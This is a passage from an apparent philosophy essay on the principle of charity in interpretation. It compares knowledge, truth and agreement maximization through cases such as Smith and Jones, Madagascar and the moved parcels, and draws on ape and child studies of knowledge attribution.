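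### Counting facts instead of sentences

An obvious repair is to count each known fact once, however many sentences express it. If "Jones" refers to Smith, four of the eight sentences in the table express only the fact that Smith is Smith, and two express the fact that he is raking leaves, which makes two facts. If "Jones" refers to Jones, her sentences express all four facts that she knows. The correct interpretation then has the higher count, by 4 to 2, and by 7 to 5 after the day of watching. This assumes that "Jones is raking leaves" and "This guy is raking leaves" express the same fact when both are about Smith. Someone who distinguished facts as finely as sentences would get the first count again.

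The repair works only if the speaker has no other way of talking about Jones. At the market she may also have pointed to him and thought, "That guy is at the market." This sentence expresses her knowledge of where Jones was, whatever "Jones" refers to. Once the other sentences with "that guy" are included, both interpretations capture everything she knows, and they tie at 7 to 7. "Jones" could even refer to the moon without reducing the score, because the sentences without "Jones" already express everything she knows. Al-Khalfa calls this the semantic freedom problem. Counting sentences instead still gives the wrong answer here, by 14 to 11.

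Al-Khalfa's other objection uses only the original expressions, "Jones" and "this guy." In the case after the day of watching, we can swap their references, so that "Jones" refers to Smith and "this guy" refers to Jones. "Jones is raking leaves" then expresses something the speaker knows, and so does "This guy was at the market." The swapped interpretation ties with the correct one at 7 to 7, whether we count sentences or facts. If the speaker had not confused the two men, she would not have accepted those sentences, and the swap would have scored much worse.

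### A hundred speakers

Williamson held that the meanings of words depend on the whole community, so perhaps one muddled speaker doesn't matter. Al-Khalfa considers pooling everyone's sentences and knowledge as if they belonged to one person, but the same problems can then arise again. A better method is to score an interpretation separately for each speaker and add up the scores.

Suppose there are 100 speakers, and 30 of them mistake Smith for Jones. In one day, each of the 30 learns 100 things about Smith. Their sentences about these things score 3,000 points if "Jones" refers to Jones and 6,000 if it refers to Smith. All 100 speakers also know ten things about Jones, which adds 1,000 points to the correct interpretation only, leaving it 2,000 points behind. The other 70 speakers accept "Jones is not this guy," which expresses knowledge only if "Jones" refers to Jones, but this adds only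 70 points. By my arithmetic, about a dozen confused speakers would be enough for the Smith interpretation to score higher.

If we count facts for each speaker instead, the two interpretations tie whenever people have other words for Jones, no matter how many of them are confused. A single speaker who can tell the men apart is enough to defeat the swapped interpretation, but nothing defeats it if everyone makes the same mistake.

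### Madagascar

Names sometimes change their reference, and knowledge maximization might be expected to handle these cases well, because people gradually learn more about the new bearer than they knew about the old one. The standard example is Madagascar, a name that once belonged to part of the African mainland. In Al-Khalfa's version, Marco Polo hears the name from Arab sailors and uses it correctly for that region. He knows from them that it was invaded and was peaceful, but he also believes it is an island. A few days later he finds an island, decides it must be Madagascar, and settles there for the rest of his life.

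When he first lands, "Madagascar" still refers to the mainland region. By the time he is eighty, most people would say it refers to the island.

| | Sentences: mainland | Sentences: island | Facts: mainland | Facts: island |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When he lands | 5 | 6 | 5 | 2 |
| At eighty | 8 | 12 | 8 | 5 |

Counting facts gives the right answer when Polo lands and the wrong one when he is old, and counting sentences does the reverse. Even when counting sentences gives the right answer, it does so partly by luck, since Polo would get the same score if he learned as much about the island in an afternoon. The passage of time seems to matter, but neither count explains why.

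Michaelson (2022), in *The Vagaries of Reference*, points out that Polo in fact never saw the island. European mapmakers drew a large island labelled "Madagascar" because of his book, and a Portuguese captain, Diogo Dias, came across the real one about 1500, after a storm blew him off course. Michaelson suggests that a mistaken use of a name can turn out to have started a new practice, much as a Louis Armstrong record turned out to be the first scat singing. On this view, what a speaker refers to can depend on what happens later, as truth maximization implied about Ruth's first morning in the vat. The comparison makes this less odd for a public name, which belongs to a practice that lasts for centuries, but it doesn't help much with one person's private thoughts.

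### The same tables for truth and agreement

The speaker truly believes everything she knows about the two men. If we stipulate that she has no other true beliefs about them, we can therefore replace "known" with "truly believed" in each table without changing the numbers. Al-Khalfa concludes that true belief does no better than knowledge. Agreement does no better either. For an interpreter who knows both men and shares the speaker's true beliefs about them, more of the speaker's sentences express shared beliefs if "Jones" refers to Smith.

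Williamson would not start from a list of what the speaker knows. Al-Khalfa answers this objection with two complete interpretations that ascribe the same knowledge to the speaker, in the correct amount, and differ only about "Jones". The total amount of knowledge therefore gives no reason to prefer either one. Any preference must come from the relation between her knowledge and her words, and the counts for that relation gave the wrong results.

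### Which repairs work

Williamson used naturalness to exclude gerrymandered interpretations, and it helps exclude the wilder ones. Al-Khalfa mentions an interpretation on which every sentence a speaker accepts expresses a different mathematical truth that she knows. It gets a perfect score but is about as unnatural as an interpretation can be. Naturalness can't decide between Jones and Smith, however, because they are equally natural things for a name to refer to. Williamson also thought that reference should stay constant between similar situations, and this would break the ties in favour of Jones, since "Jones" referred to him the day before. It is harder to say how much weight constancy should have, because it must outweigh a lead of five sentences (12 to 7) for the name to stay with Jones after the day of watching, but must not outweigh a lead of four (12 to 8) for "Madagascar" to come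 to refer to the island.

To fix this, Jackman weighs commitments instead of counting them. One commitment is more *entrenched* than another if the person would keep the first and give up the second on learning that one of them was false. This deals with the dog example, because the belief that John has exactly three dogs carries as much weight as all its consequences put together. It also deals with ordinary misidentifications. Jackman imagines himself walking under air conditioners and taking the drips for rain. If "rain" covered the drips, a few more of his remarks would be true, but he would have to give up his much more entrenched view that rain doesn't come from air conditioners.

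Weighting also gives good results in Al-Khalfa's cases, although neither author applies it to them. If someone told the speaker that the man with the rake was not the man from the market, she would keep "Jones was at the market" and drop "Jones is raking leaves", together with everything she had memorized for the painter. A hundred sentences she would abandon at once should carry little weight. Polo would probably react the same way during his first week on the island. At eighty he would more likely say that the sailors must have been talking about somewhere else, and that Madagascar is where he lives. So weighting can explain why time makes a difference.

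Jackman admits that someone might prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, in which case the weights of their commitments are not well defined. He accepts that what the person means may then be indeterminate as well. A weighted total can also favour a few entrenched commitments over a large majority of others, so it gives even less support than a simple count to the claim that most beliefs are true.

The other repair is to ask where each judgement came from. Gareth Evans, who brought the Madagascar case into philosophy in 1973, proposed something like this for names. As the University of Washington's *Evans* explains, he thought that a name refers to the dominant source of the information that speakers associate with it, not to whatever fits that information best. In one of his examples, a young man known as Turnip leaves his town. Fifty years later a stranger arrives, the old people mistake him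 for Turnip and call him by that name, and younger people pick it up. If the younger people have heard little about the first man, the name eventually comes to refer to the stranger, but if the old people have passed on enough stories about the first man, it may still refer to him.

"Dominant" is still vague. If it meant the source of the most information, the day of watching would make Smith the dominant source for "Jones". Williamson can use the idea without defining dominance by quantity if he asks what each judgement is based on, as he did with Emanuel's guesses. Al-Khalfa's method doesn't take that basis into account, since it counts a sentence whenever its content matches something the speaker knows, whatever led her to accept it.

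If "Jones" refers to Smith, "Jones is this guy" means that Smith is Smith, which she knows. But she accepts the sentence because the man in the distance resembles the butcher. If the butcher had been raking leaves instead, she would have accepted the same sentence on the same basis, and it would have been false if "Jones" referred to Smith. Her judgement is therefore not safe, in McGlynn's sense, so it is arguably not knowledge. The same applies to "Jones is raking leaves" and to everything else she accepts about "Jones" only because she has mistaken Smith for him.

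If we leave out such sentences, the correct interpretation wins by 4 to 3 instead of losing by 4 to 6. After the day of watching, it wins by 7 to 6, and by 11 to 8 when "that guy" is included. The swapped interpretation falls from 7 to 2. Among the hundred speakers, Jones now leads by at least 1,000 points. These are my recalculations, and they hold only if we count sentences or judgements. If we counted facts, the case with "that guy" would still be a tie, because she has a properly based judgement for each fact on either interpretation. Williamson's principle is about judgements, so this suits him.

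The case of Madagascar is less clear. When Polo lands, the count favours the mainland by 5 to 3. When he is eighty, it favours the island by 12 to 8, but only if his judgements about "Madagascar" no longer depend on his old mistake about the sailors' stories. Perhaps they don't, since he has called the island Madagascar for most of his life and would continue to do so if someone corrected him. But this dependence is a matter of degree, and counting judgements won't determine the year in which the name came to refer to the island.

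An interpreter who maximizes truth can't use this repair so easily. If "Jones" refers to Smith, the sentence "Jones is raking leaves" is true, however the speaker came to believe it. The interpreter could refuse to count true judgements that rest on a mistaken identification, but the aim of maximizing truth would not by itself give her a reason to.

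## The subject who lacks the interpreter's evidence

The speaker who took Smith for Jones could at least see the man she was wrong about. Often, though, a subject has had no contact with a fact that the interpreter knows. For example, you may have read that the railway has cancelled a friend's train while she is still walking to the station. If you rely on that news to work out what she thinks about the train, you will probably get her wrong. Williamson's principle deals with such cases through the idea of being in a position to know.

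### Being in a position to know

You are in a position to know a fact if you could know it from where you are, for instance by looking. In *Knowledge and Its Limits*, Williamson added that nothing must prevent you from knowing it. Good eyesight and intelligence, for example, don't put you in a position to know the contents of a letter that is still sealed. If you are in a position to know something, and you have done everything you can from there to settle whether it is true, then you know it. You can also be in a position to know the time without knowing it, as when there is a clock on the wall and you haven't looked up. You can only be in a position to know what is true, so nobody is in a position to know that it is noon when it is one o'clock.

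If a subject is not in a position to know something, an interpreter who ascribes a belief in it ascribes no knowledge, even if the belief is true, so knowledge maximization gives her no reason to ascribe it. Williamson illustrated this with an unseen coin and the unfamiliar word "Toda". In one version of the example, a gambler calls "Toda" at coin tosses, and the interpreter has narrowed its meaning to heads or tails. The gambler has called it at ten coins in plain view, all showing heads. Fully confident in his luck, he has also called it at 100 tosses he never saw, of which 42 landed heads and 58 tails.

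| If "Toda" means | True of coins in view | True of unseen coins | Total true | Known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| heads | 10 | 42 | 52 | 10 |
| tails | 0 | 58 | 58 | 0 |

Truth maximization favours tails, and so does agreement maximization if the interpreter saw how every coin landed. Knowledge maximization favours heads. The unseen tosses don't count for either meaning, because the gambler was in no position to know how they landed.

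Good odds do not put someone in a position to know, as Williamson's lottery example shows. Suppose that Mara holds one of a million tickets. The organizers have drawn the winning number but not announced it, and her ticket has lost. On her evidence, the chance that it has lost is 999,999 in a million. Williamson held that she still doesn't know that it has lost, and that a friend with the same evidence would have no right to tell her flatly that it has.

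Under knowledge maximization, an interpreter who has seen the winning number has no reason to credit Mara with the belief that her ticket has lost, but does have reason to credit her with the belief that it has *almost certainly* lost, because she knows the odds. This fits the many ticket holders who wait for the results. But some people throw their tickets away on the way home, and it is natural to say that they believe outright that they have lost. Knowledge maximization allows this belief but gives the interpreter no reason to ascribe it, even though it is true and nearly all their evidence supports it.

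Williamson's case of Stone Age people and quantum mechanics involves a much larger gap in evidence. An interpreter who knows modern physics could assign some truth of quantum mechanics to each sentence that a Stone Age hunter accepts. The hunter's beliefs would then all be true, but none would be knowledge, since he accepts the sentences because he has seen a deer or felt the cold, and such experiences don't put him in a position to know truths of quantum mechanics.

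A cleverer interpreter might pair "There is a deer" with a very long description of particles that is true whenever a deer is near. The hunter's sighting of the deer would then have some relevance to what he accepts. Williamson has to appeal to naturalness to exclude this interpretation.

### The hidden side of the ball

Almost everything people say goes a little beyond what they can see. Williamson discusses a ball that is red on the side facing the viewer and green on the hidden side. Suppose Mara looks at it and says, "That ball is red." Her statement is false if "red" has its ordinary meaning, but if "red" means "red on the side facing me", her statement is true and she knows that it is.

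The second, more cautious meaning also yields more knowledge over time. If Mara calls 200 things red at a glance over a year, and 190 of them are red all round, at most 190 of these judgements are knowledge on the ordinary meaning, but all 200 are on the cautious one. An interpreter who always chose the cautious meaning would end up attributing to Mara no opinions about the backs of things. Requiring that people be in a position to know thus stops interpreters from giving them too much credit, but it can also lead interpreters to limit what people think to what is in view.

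Williamson replied by appealing to naturalness again, arguing that being red is a more natural property for a word to stand for than being red on whichever side faces the speaker. Mara's reaction supports him, since she will say that the ball isn't red after all when she turns it over, much as Beatrice took back what she had said about swans. The reply works for the ball, but it means that a more natural interpretation can be correct even though it credits the subject with less knowledge. It is unclear how much knowledge the interpreter should give up for how much naturalness.

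### Five parcels

Naturalness cannot decide between rival interpretations that are equally natural. Suppose that yesterday evening Mara watched a courier carry five parcels into a shop. Overnight a driver moved them to a depot across town that she has never heard of. This morning she is standing opposite the shop. The interpreter has worked out all of Mara's language except the word "gavo".

Mara accepts ten sentences containing "gavo". Five say where the parcels are, such as "The red parcel is at the gavo." The other five describe what she sees. She says the gavo has a blue door, a flat roof, a striped awning, a cat in the window and a bicycle outside. The depot happens to have a blue door and a flat roof too, but no awning, cat or bicycle.

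| If "gavo" means | About the parcels | About what she sees | True | Known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the shop | 5 false | 5 true, and she knows them | 5 | 5 |
| the depot | 5 true by luck | 2 true by luck, 3 false | 7 | 0 |

Mara obviously means the shop. Truth maximization gives the wrong answer by 7 to 5, and knowledge maximization gives the right one by 5 to 0. The case has the same structure as Emanuel's, except that Mara has made no mistake in reasoning. She saw where the parcels went, but nobody told her about the driver.

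The result for agreement maximization depends on how much the interpreter has found out. Suppose she can see the shop, has visited the depot, and believes each parcel is in the shop until she hears that the driver has moved it. If she has heard about *k* of the five moves, she agrees with Mara on 10 − *k* sentences if "gavo" means the shop and on 2 + *k* if it means the depot.

| Moves the interpreter has heard about | Agreement if "gavo" means the shop | Agreement if "gavo" means the depot |
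|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 2 |
| 1 | 9 | 3 |
| 2 | 8 | 4 |
| 3 | 7 | 5 |
| 4 | 6 | 6 |
| 5 | 5 | 7 |

An interpreter who has missed four of the moves gets Mara right by a wide margin, because she shares most of Mara's mistakes. Each further move she learns of reduces the margin, and once she knows about all five she gets Mara wrong. In the mining district, the geologist did better than the traveller because she knew more. But the miner also knew that the nugget was pyrite, so learning this brought the interpreter's beliefs closer to the miner's, whereas learning about the depot moves them further from Mara's. Agreement maximization works best when the interpreter has roughly the same evidence as the subject, and having either more or less can lead her to misinterpret.

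Davidson allows for explicable error, so he would excuse Mara's five mistakes because she was asleep when the driver came. But as with the hares at dusk, this explanation depends on what the subject was in a position to know, not on agreement with the interpreter.

### The same question without the word

Knowledge maximization did well with "gavo" because the word also appeared in five sentences that Mara knew to be true of the shop. The next case doesn't involve the word. Mara has said nothing about the parcels this morning, and the interpreter wants to know where she thinks the red one is.

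| What Mara thinks about the red parcel | True | Known | Shared by a fully informed interpreter |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is at the depot | yes | no | yes |
| It is at the shop | no | no | no |
| She has no opinion | – | no | – |

Truth maximization and agreement maximization both favour the interpretation on which Mara believes that the parcel is at the depot, which is absurd. Knowledge maximization ranks all three interpretations equally, because none of them adds to what Mara knows. She couldn't know that the parcel is at the depot, she couldn't know that it is at the shop because that is false, and having no opinion adds no knowledge.

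Williamson might try to rule out the belief about the depot on other grounds. Mara has never had any dealings with the depot, so she has no channel for acquiring knowledge of it, and on his account she can't refer to it. That seems right, but the interpreter can instead attribute to her the belief that the red parcel is somewhere other than the shop, which doesn't require her to refer to the depot. This belief would be true by luck and would not be knowledge, so it ties with the others.

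Siantonas assumes that the interpreter may not choose which states are beliefs. This removes one of the three candidates, because if Mara has an opinion about the red parcel, the interpreter must find a content for it. The assumption doesn't help the interpreter choose between "at the shop" and "somewhere else".

Mara's next action may show what she believes. If she wants the parcel and crosses the road to the shop, Lewis's requirement that beliefs and desires make sense of behaviour counts against ascribing to her the belief that the parcel is somewhere else. But that requirement is separate from charity, and it helps only when there is relevant behaviour. People never act on many of their opinions, and Mara may have her hands full and not intend to collect anything today.

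Siantonas's second clause does better. It breaks ties by considering what the subject would know in the closest possible situations. If the driver had stayed at home, Mara's opinion would have been knowledge provided that its content was that the parcel is at the shop. This gives the right answer, but the principle is now of a different kind. McGlynn points out that a rule about merely possible knowledge no longer implies that people's beliefs tend actually to be knowledge, or even to be true. Williamson wanted to use that implication against the sceptic.

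The second clause also depends on which situations are closest. Suppose the depot sends a text message about each delivery, and Mara missed hers only because her phone was off. A situation in which she reads the message is at least as close as one in which the driver stays at home, and in it she knows that the parcel has left the shop. An interpreter must not attribute that knowledge to Mara as she actually is this morning. The interpreter can avoid doing so by asking what would happen to the opinion Mara already has. If the message had arrived, Mara would have given up that opinion and formed another. But to conclude this, the interpreter has to suppose that the message would contradict the opinion, which is close to assuming that Mara thinks the parcel is at the shop.

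The obvious reason for choosing the shop is that Mara saw the parcel go in and has heard nothing since. An interpreter applying knowledge maximization can use this evidence to decide what she knows, such as that the parcel was in the shop last night, but the principle includes no rule about what she should conclude when her evidence is misleading. A principle about what it is reasonable to believe on her evidence would break the tie, but it would have to be added to Williamson's principle, which does not imply it.

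### Telling what someone could know

Even where knowledge maximization gives a clear answer, an interpreter may have trouble applying it. She is supposed to work out what Mara thinks by considering what Mara is in a position to know, but that seems to depend on what Mara thinks. Two people may look at the same chessboard from the same bench, and only the one who has learned the rules is in a position to know that it is checkmate. Similarly, if someone had convinced Mara that the shopfront was a painted board put up by a film crew, that belief would prevent her from being in a position to know that it was a shop, even while she looked straight at it.

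The circle is harmless if the principle is constitutive. Each complete interpretation specifies everything that Mara thinks, including what she thinks about chess and film crews. We can work out how much she would know if each interpretation were correct and then compare the totals, so we don't have to settle what she could know before we consider the interpretations.

An actual interpreter cannot survey all the complete interpretations and has to start somewhere. Williamson (2022), in *Where Did It Come From?*, suggests starting with what someone does *not* know, which is often easy to tell without having any idea what they believe. If you didn't eat the banana, you can be sure that I don't know that you ate it, but you may still wonder whether I think you did. If a man is snoring with his eyes shut, you can tell that he isn't seeing an apple, but not whether he is dreaming of one. One animal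 may also know that another can't see a piece of fruit because a bush is in the way.

Finding out what someone knows takes more evidence than finding out what they don't know. When two people look at an apple together, each can usually tell that the other sees it by checking that their eyes are open and pointed at it and that nothing blocks the view. But Williamson grants that a person can see an apple without seeing *that* it is an apple. The apple may have an odd shape, or the person may suspect that it is wax or may never have heard of apples. In such cases the interpreter needs to know something about what the person thinks.

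This difference matters when an interpreter has more evidence than her subject. The interpreter only needs the easier, negative judgement to avoid crediting Mara with the interpreter's own information about the depot. She can make it by noticing that Mara was asleep when the driver came, that the depot is out of sight and that nobody has phoned. She doesn't have to know where Mara thinks the parcel is. The judgement can be wrong, because people also learn things from neighbours and tyre tracks, so the interpreter has to know a fair amount about Mara's morning. But it concerns what information has reached Mara, which the interpreter can investigate before she has settled what Mara's words mean.

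### Working down from full knowledge

In the same essay, Williamson proposes that interpreters begin by treating the other person as knowing whatever is relevant and then look for obstacles to that knowledge. He takes the idea from the philosopher Robert Gordon, who calls this default "the shared world". This default saves effort. If every animal in a group kept a map of its surroundings, a separate map of how each of the others mapped them, and so on for maps of maps, the task would soon be impossible. It is much easier for each animal to keep a single map, mark where the others are on it, and note what each of them can't see from there.

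Williamson thinks this also corrects a misleading impression his earlier work may have given, that knowledge maximization is a device for choosing between interpretations already drawn up. Interpreters who work down from a subject who knows everything cannot begin without ascribing knowledge. He claims that, on matters that concern the people involved, subtracting from full knowledge is usually easier than building up from none. Starting from full knowledge does not require believing that everyone knows nearly everything, since hardly anyone knows, to use his example, which insects are under which stones.

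In the parcel case, however, a fully informed interpreter begins by treating Mara as knowing that the red parcel is at the depot. The interpreter drops this assumption only when she notices an obstacle to Mara's knowing it. If she overlooks the obstacle, she continues to attribute her own information to Mara. She therefore starts with the same assumption as an agreement maximizer, and avoids the same mistake only if she thoroughly checks what Mara has missed.

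Williamson considers whether the default suits the modern world, where people's circumstances vary so much. He replies that knowledge differed greatly even among small bands of hunter-gatherers. Children knew less than adults, and both sides knew it. Groups of strangers met and had to make sense of each other. This is a fair reply about people, who share most of their surroundings and have similar senses. It is less reassuring about an interpreter, such as a machine, that knows about far more than any one subject has seen. For nearly everything it knows, such an interpreter would have to note some obstacle that keeps the subject from knowing it too.

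It is also unclear what the interpreter should attribute to Mara once she has stopped attributing to her knowledge of where the parcel is. The world they share no longer helps the interpreter choose a replacement. Williamson lists how false beliefs are "finally acknowledged" among the details that future research has to supply.

### What apes, monkeys and children keep track of

Psychologists have studied how people and other animals treat others who lack their evidence. *Social cognition and metacognition in great apes* describes experiments in which Hare and colleagues put a dominant and a subordinate chimpanzee on opposite sides of a room containing two pieces of food. A dominant chimpanzee takes any food she can see. In some trials, a barrier hid one piece from her but not from the subordinate, and subordinates tended to go for that piece. The subordinate, as the better-informed interpreter,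 did not treat its rival as having seen everything it had seen.

After reviewing many experiments of this kind, Phillips, Buckwalter and colleagues (2020), in *Knowledge before belief*, concluded that the capacity to attribute knowledge is more basic than the capacity to attribute belief. They meant that it appears earlier in evolution and in childhood, and that adults exercise it faster. To count as attributing knowledge in their sense, an observer must satisfy four conditions:

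1. The observer attributes only what it takes to be true.
2. It distinguishes knowledge from beliefs that merely happen to be true.
3. It can treat others as knowing things that it doesn't know itself.
4. It does not tie knowledge to a single sense, such as sight.

The second condition is the hardest to test. Someone who knows where the food is also has a true belief about it, and the knowledge and the belief would lead her to the same place. Nagel (2020) remarks in *The distinctive character of knowledge* that this makes it hard to explain why we naturally see an action as driven by one rather than the other. Horschler, Santos and MacLean separated the two with rhesus macaques, in an experiment that Williamson discusses at length. The monkeys watched a person see a piece of fruit go into one of two boxes. Then, while a screen blocked the person's view, either the fruit came out of its box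 and went straight back in, or the box merely opened and closed.

In both conditions the person should still believe that the fruit is in that box. But the monkeys looked longer at a reach into the wrong box only when the fruit had stayed where it was. Looking longer is a standard sign of surprise. Apparently they expected the person to know where the fruit was if it hadn't moved, but not if it had moved while she couldn't see it, even though it was back in the same place. A truth maximizer would not distinguish between the two conditions, because the person's belief is true in both. The experimenters say the monkeys attribute an "awareness relation" rather than knowledge, a distinction Williamson finds unclear.

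The third condition separates knowledge most sharply from agreement. In an experiment by Krachun and colleagues, which Phillips and colleagues describe, chimpanzees and bonobos could see that a human competitor saw which of two containers held food, but they could not see it themselves. They then markedly preferred the container that the competitor reached for. They ignored his hand if they had been shown that the food was in the other container, so they weren't blindly following it. Similarly, when Behne and colleagues hid an object so that one-year-olds could not tell which of two boxes it was in, the infants looked in the box that the experimenter pointed to.

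An interpreter who has no opinion about where the food is can't look for agreement with the other person about its location. She can still judge that the other person knows *which* container it is in, and can use this to learn the answer and perhaps the person's word for it. Phillips and colleagues think that the capacity to recognise what others know is for identifying whom to learn from. It is much less useful for predicting behaviour, since if you don't know where a ball is, knowing that someone else does won't tell you where they will look.

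Their evidence about adults bears on the worry about circularity. In one study, people read short stories and said whether a character "knows" something or "thinks" it. They answered faster about knowledge, whether they attributed or denied it, and French speakers did the same with the French verbs. If people worked out what someone knows by first working out what she believes, questions about knowledge should take longer. Westra accepts the difference in *Why is knowledge faster than (true) belief?* but objects that the original paper does not explain it. Gordon's single map offers one explanation, because an observer who only has to mark what others can't see has less to keep in mind.

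The experiments support the practical claim that interpreters can judge who has had access to a fact without first finding out what everyone believes. They don't show that knowledge is what makes an interpretation correct, because people might find knowledge easiest to think about and still be using it as a rule of thumb. Williamson grants that the psychology doesn't settle which distinctions matter most to a theory of knowledge, although he takes it as a hint.

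### How much these experiments show

Critics mostly accept that something knowledge-like comes first, but they doubt that it is knowledge in the full sense. Rakoczy and Proft (2022), in *Knowledge before belief ascription?*, use the example of Eve, who has seen Clark Kent, who is Superman, go into a house. Eve knows that Superman is in the house only if she knows that Clark Kent and Superman are the same man. Knowledge therefore depends on how a person thinks of a thing as well as on whether she has witnessed it. According to Rakoczy and Proft, children begin to understand this at about four, when they also begin to understand false belief. Before that, they keep track of *what* others have seen but not of how others think of it.

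This seriously limits what an interpreter can learn by tracking access. She may establish that Eve watched a certain man go through the door and still not know which of several thoughts to ascribe to Eve. If Rakoczy and Proft are right, adults should lose their advantage in speed when a question about knowledge depends on how someone thinks of a thing. They proposed an experiment to test this but did not report a result.

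Handley-Miner and Young (2021), in *Do knowledge representations facilitate learning under epistemic uncertainty?*, object that the experiments are simpler than most everyday situations. In the experiments, the other person either has a perfect view of the box or has her back turned, and the subject can see which. But if you watch strangers eating an unfamiliar fruit, you can't tell whether they know it is healthy or are just very hungry. People often know part of what matters, and we have to guess how much from their reputation or from what they tell us. An interpreter who wants to know whether Mara has heard about the driver usually faces this uncertainty too.

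The evidence about very young children has also become less secure. Phillips and colleagues considered it uncontroversial that infants take account of others' knowledge from about six months. *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults* (2025), a collaboration between many laboratories, tested whether people look ahead to different places depending on whether an agent knows or is ignorant. The 703 adults did, but the 521 toddlers, aged between 18 and 27 months, did not, although toddlers in pilot studies had looked ahead to where an agent's goal would take her. A null result with one method doesn't refute the earlier findings, but the sample was large, and the claim about infants now needs more support.

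In Townrow and Krupenye's *Bonobos point more for ignorant than knowledgeable social partners* (2025), a bonobo watched someone hide a treat under one of several cups. Its human partner sometimes saw this too. The partner then asked where the food was and waited ten seconds before doing anything, as Smithsonian Magazine's *When Bonobos Know What You Don't, They'll Tell You* reports. The bonobos pointed to the right cup more often and more quickly when the partner had not seen where the treat went. They were adjusting their communication to the evidence he lacked.

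Only three bonobos took part. Catherine Crockford of the CNRS in Lyon told Michigan Public (2025) that at least two of them showed the effect, and called the study a valuable contribution. Tauzin, in *Communicative mentalization is limited in nonhuman great apes*, replies that experiments with much larger samples, in which earlier experience could not have influenced the participants, suggest that the ability may be specific to humans. The bonobo study can show at most that some apes are capable of this, not that apes in general do it spontaneously.

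### Ignorance and false belief

One of the experiments also closely parallels the tie over the red parcel. Marticorena and colleagues, whose work Phillips and colleagues report, let monkeys watch a person see an object move into one of two boxes. The person then looked away, and the object moved to the other box. An observer who understood false belief would expect her to reach into the first box, while one who attributed its own information to her would expect her to reach into the second. The monkeys looked equally long whichever box she reached into. But when she had seen where the object ended up, they were surprised if she reached into the wrong box. So when she hadn't seen the second move, they seem to have noticed that she didn't know where the object was, but to have had no expectation about where she would reach.

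Chimpanzees behaved similarly when Kaminski and colleagues had them compete for food. They distinguished a competitor who knew where the food was from one who didn't, but not one with a false belief from one who was merely ignorant. Researchers still dispute whether apes can ever make this second distinction. *Great apes distinguish true from false beliefs in an interactive helping task* (Buttelmann, Buttelmann and colleagues, 2017) reports that great apes as a group passed a false-belief test that human one-year-olds also pass. Phillips and colleagues count this as initial evidence, but note that other researchers have proposed simpler explanations of the apes' behaviour.

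Human children typically recognize ignorance at about three and false belief at four or later. In the usual test, a child watches someone move an object while its owner is out of the room, and is then asked where the owner thinks it is. Younger children tend to give its real location, while those who pass the test give the place where the owner last saw it. They would say that Mara thinks the red parcel is at the shop, even though they had watched the driver take it to the depot.

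## Charity relative to the subject's own evidence

Children who pass the false-belief test judge what the object's owner thinks by her evidence, although they know something she doesn't. Several philosophers have built the same idea into the principle of charity. On their versions, an interpreter should ascribe the beliefs that it would be reasonable, or at least humanly natural, to hold on the subject's own evidence. These beliefs need not agree with the interpreter's, be true, or amount to knowledge.

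### Grandy's party

The American philosopher Richard Grandy proposed a rule of this kind, the principle of humanity, in *Reference, meaning, and belief* (1973). As Siantonas explains, Grandy thought the main purpose of translating people's words is to predict what they will do. A translation helps us work out their beliefs and desires, and from these we predict their behaviour. We don't know their beliefs and desires at the start, but we know how our own are connected, so we can use ourselves as a model. If a translation connects someone's beliefs and desires in a way "too bizarre for us to make sense of", it is useless for prediction.

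Siantonas illustrates this with a bridegroom. If he wants to dance with his bride but believes he will look clumsy, we can guess that he will dance anyway. But if a translation had him wanting to dance with an abacus and believing that this would halve the number of shots Leeds United take at goal, we would have no idea what he would do next.

Grandy used another example against truth maximization. Paul arrives at a party, looks at a man holding a martini glass and says, "The man with a martini is a philosopher." The man is not a philosopher, but a philosopher is drinking a martini out of sight in the garden. A truth maximizer should interpret Paul as talking about the man in the garden, since what he says would then be true. According to the principle of humanity, Paul is talking about the man in front of him and is wrong about that man's profession. In Paul's place, we would have no thoughts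 about a man we had never seen or heard of, but we might easily misjudge someone standing in front of us.

Paul's remark is not knowledge on either interpretation, so we can't use knowledge maximization to choose between them without considering what else Paul thinks about the man. With the principle of humanity, we can choose using this remark alone. Some philosophers would distinguish the man Paul has in mind from the man his words literally describe, and the example is more convincing about the man he has in mind.

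Grandy also explained why we would have no thoughts about the man in the garden. On his view, we ordinarily assume that people can have beliefs only about things to which they have some causal connection. This again raises the question of which causal connections matter. Williamson tried to answer it by appealing to knowledge.

### Lewis's common method

Lewis's principle of charity from 1974 depends less on what people happen to be like. It requires Karl to believe what he ought to believe, given his life history of evidence. Lewis explained this with the idea of an inductive method, a rule *M* that takes a body of evidence and gives the beliefs to hold in response. An interpretation of Karl does well if there is a single method that gives approximately the right results for him and for us:

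- *M*(our evidence) ≈ our beliefs
- *M*(Karl's evidence) ≈ the beliefs that the interpretation ascribes to Karl

The interpreter knows about the driver, so her method leads her to believe that the red parcel is at the depot. The same method, applied to what Mara saw last night, leads to the belief that it is at the shop. The interpreter therefore ascribes to Mara a belief that the interpreter herself rejects. Because they share a method rather than an opinion, learning more about the driver doesn't make the interpreter any more likely to misinterpret Mara.

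The method has to be fairly simple. Otherwise an interpreter could choose one that gives sensible results for everyone except Karl and leads Karl to believe that the moon is made of cheese. The method must also suit the interpreter's own beliefs, which creates a problem like that of the traveller and the geologist. If one interpreter thinks magpies are a sign of bad luck and another doesn't, they may ascribe different expectations to a man who has just seen a magpie.

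Siantonas finds a more objective standard in Lewis's later work, where Karl's beliefs must result from a method that is actually rational. This standard also limits what Karl can find plausible before he has any evidence. When he sees a rabbit, he should give up his assumption that there are no rabbits in the area rather than conclude that this one fell out of a plane. Lewis applied a similar standard to basic desires, so Karl may want a mug of coffee but not a mug of mud.

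### Williams's two stages

Robert Williams (2021), in *The Metaphysics of Representation*, develops Lewis's approach in two stages, beginning with perception. The metal strip in a thermostat bends by different amounts at different temperatures. Each amount of bending represents a temperature because the strip has the function of bending that much when the room is that warm. Williams thinks human perceptual states represent the world in roughly the same way.

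Beliefs need a different explanation. In Williams's example, Sally has good reason to expect her garden wall to last another day, but it falls down. Nothing in Sally has malfunctioned, even though what she believed would happen did not. Williams therefore adds a second stage, in which the correct interpretation of the inner states that connect perception with action is the one that makes the person most rational. On that interpretation, Sally has a reasonable but false belief about the wall.

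The first stage helps with the earlier example of Mara and the mountain hut. The strange interpretation, Int\*, changed how things *seemed* to Mara as well as what she believed, so her beliefs still fitted her experience. Williams can object that her visual state has the function of responding to things like rain outside a window, so an interpreter may not treat it as representing snow in the Andes. Given the proper content of her experience, her belief about the snow is unreasonable.

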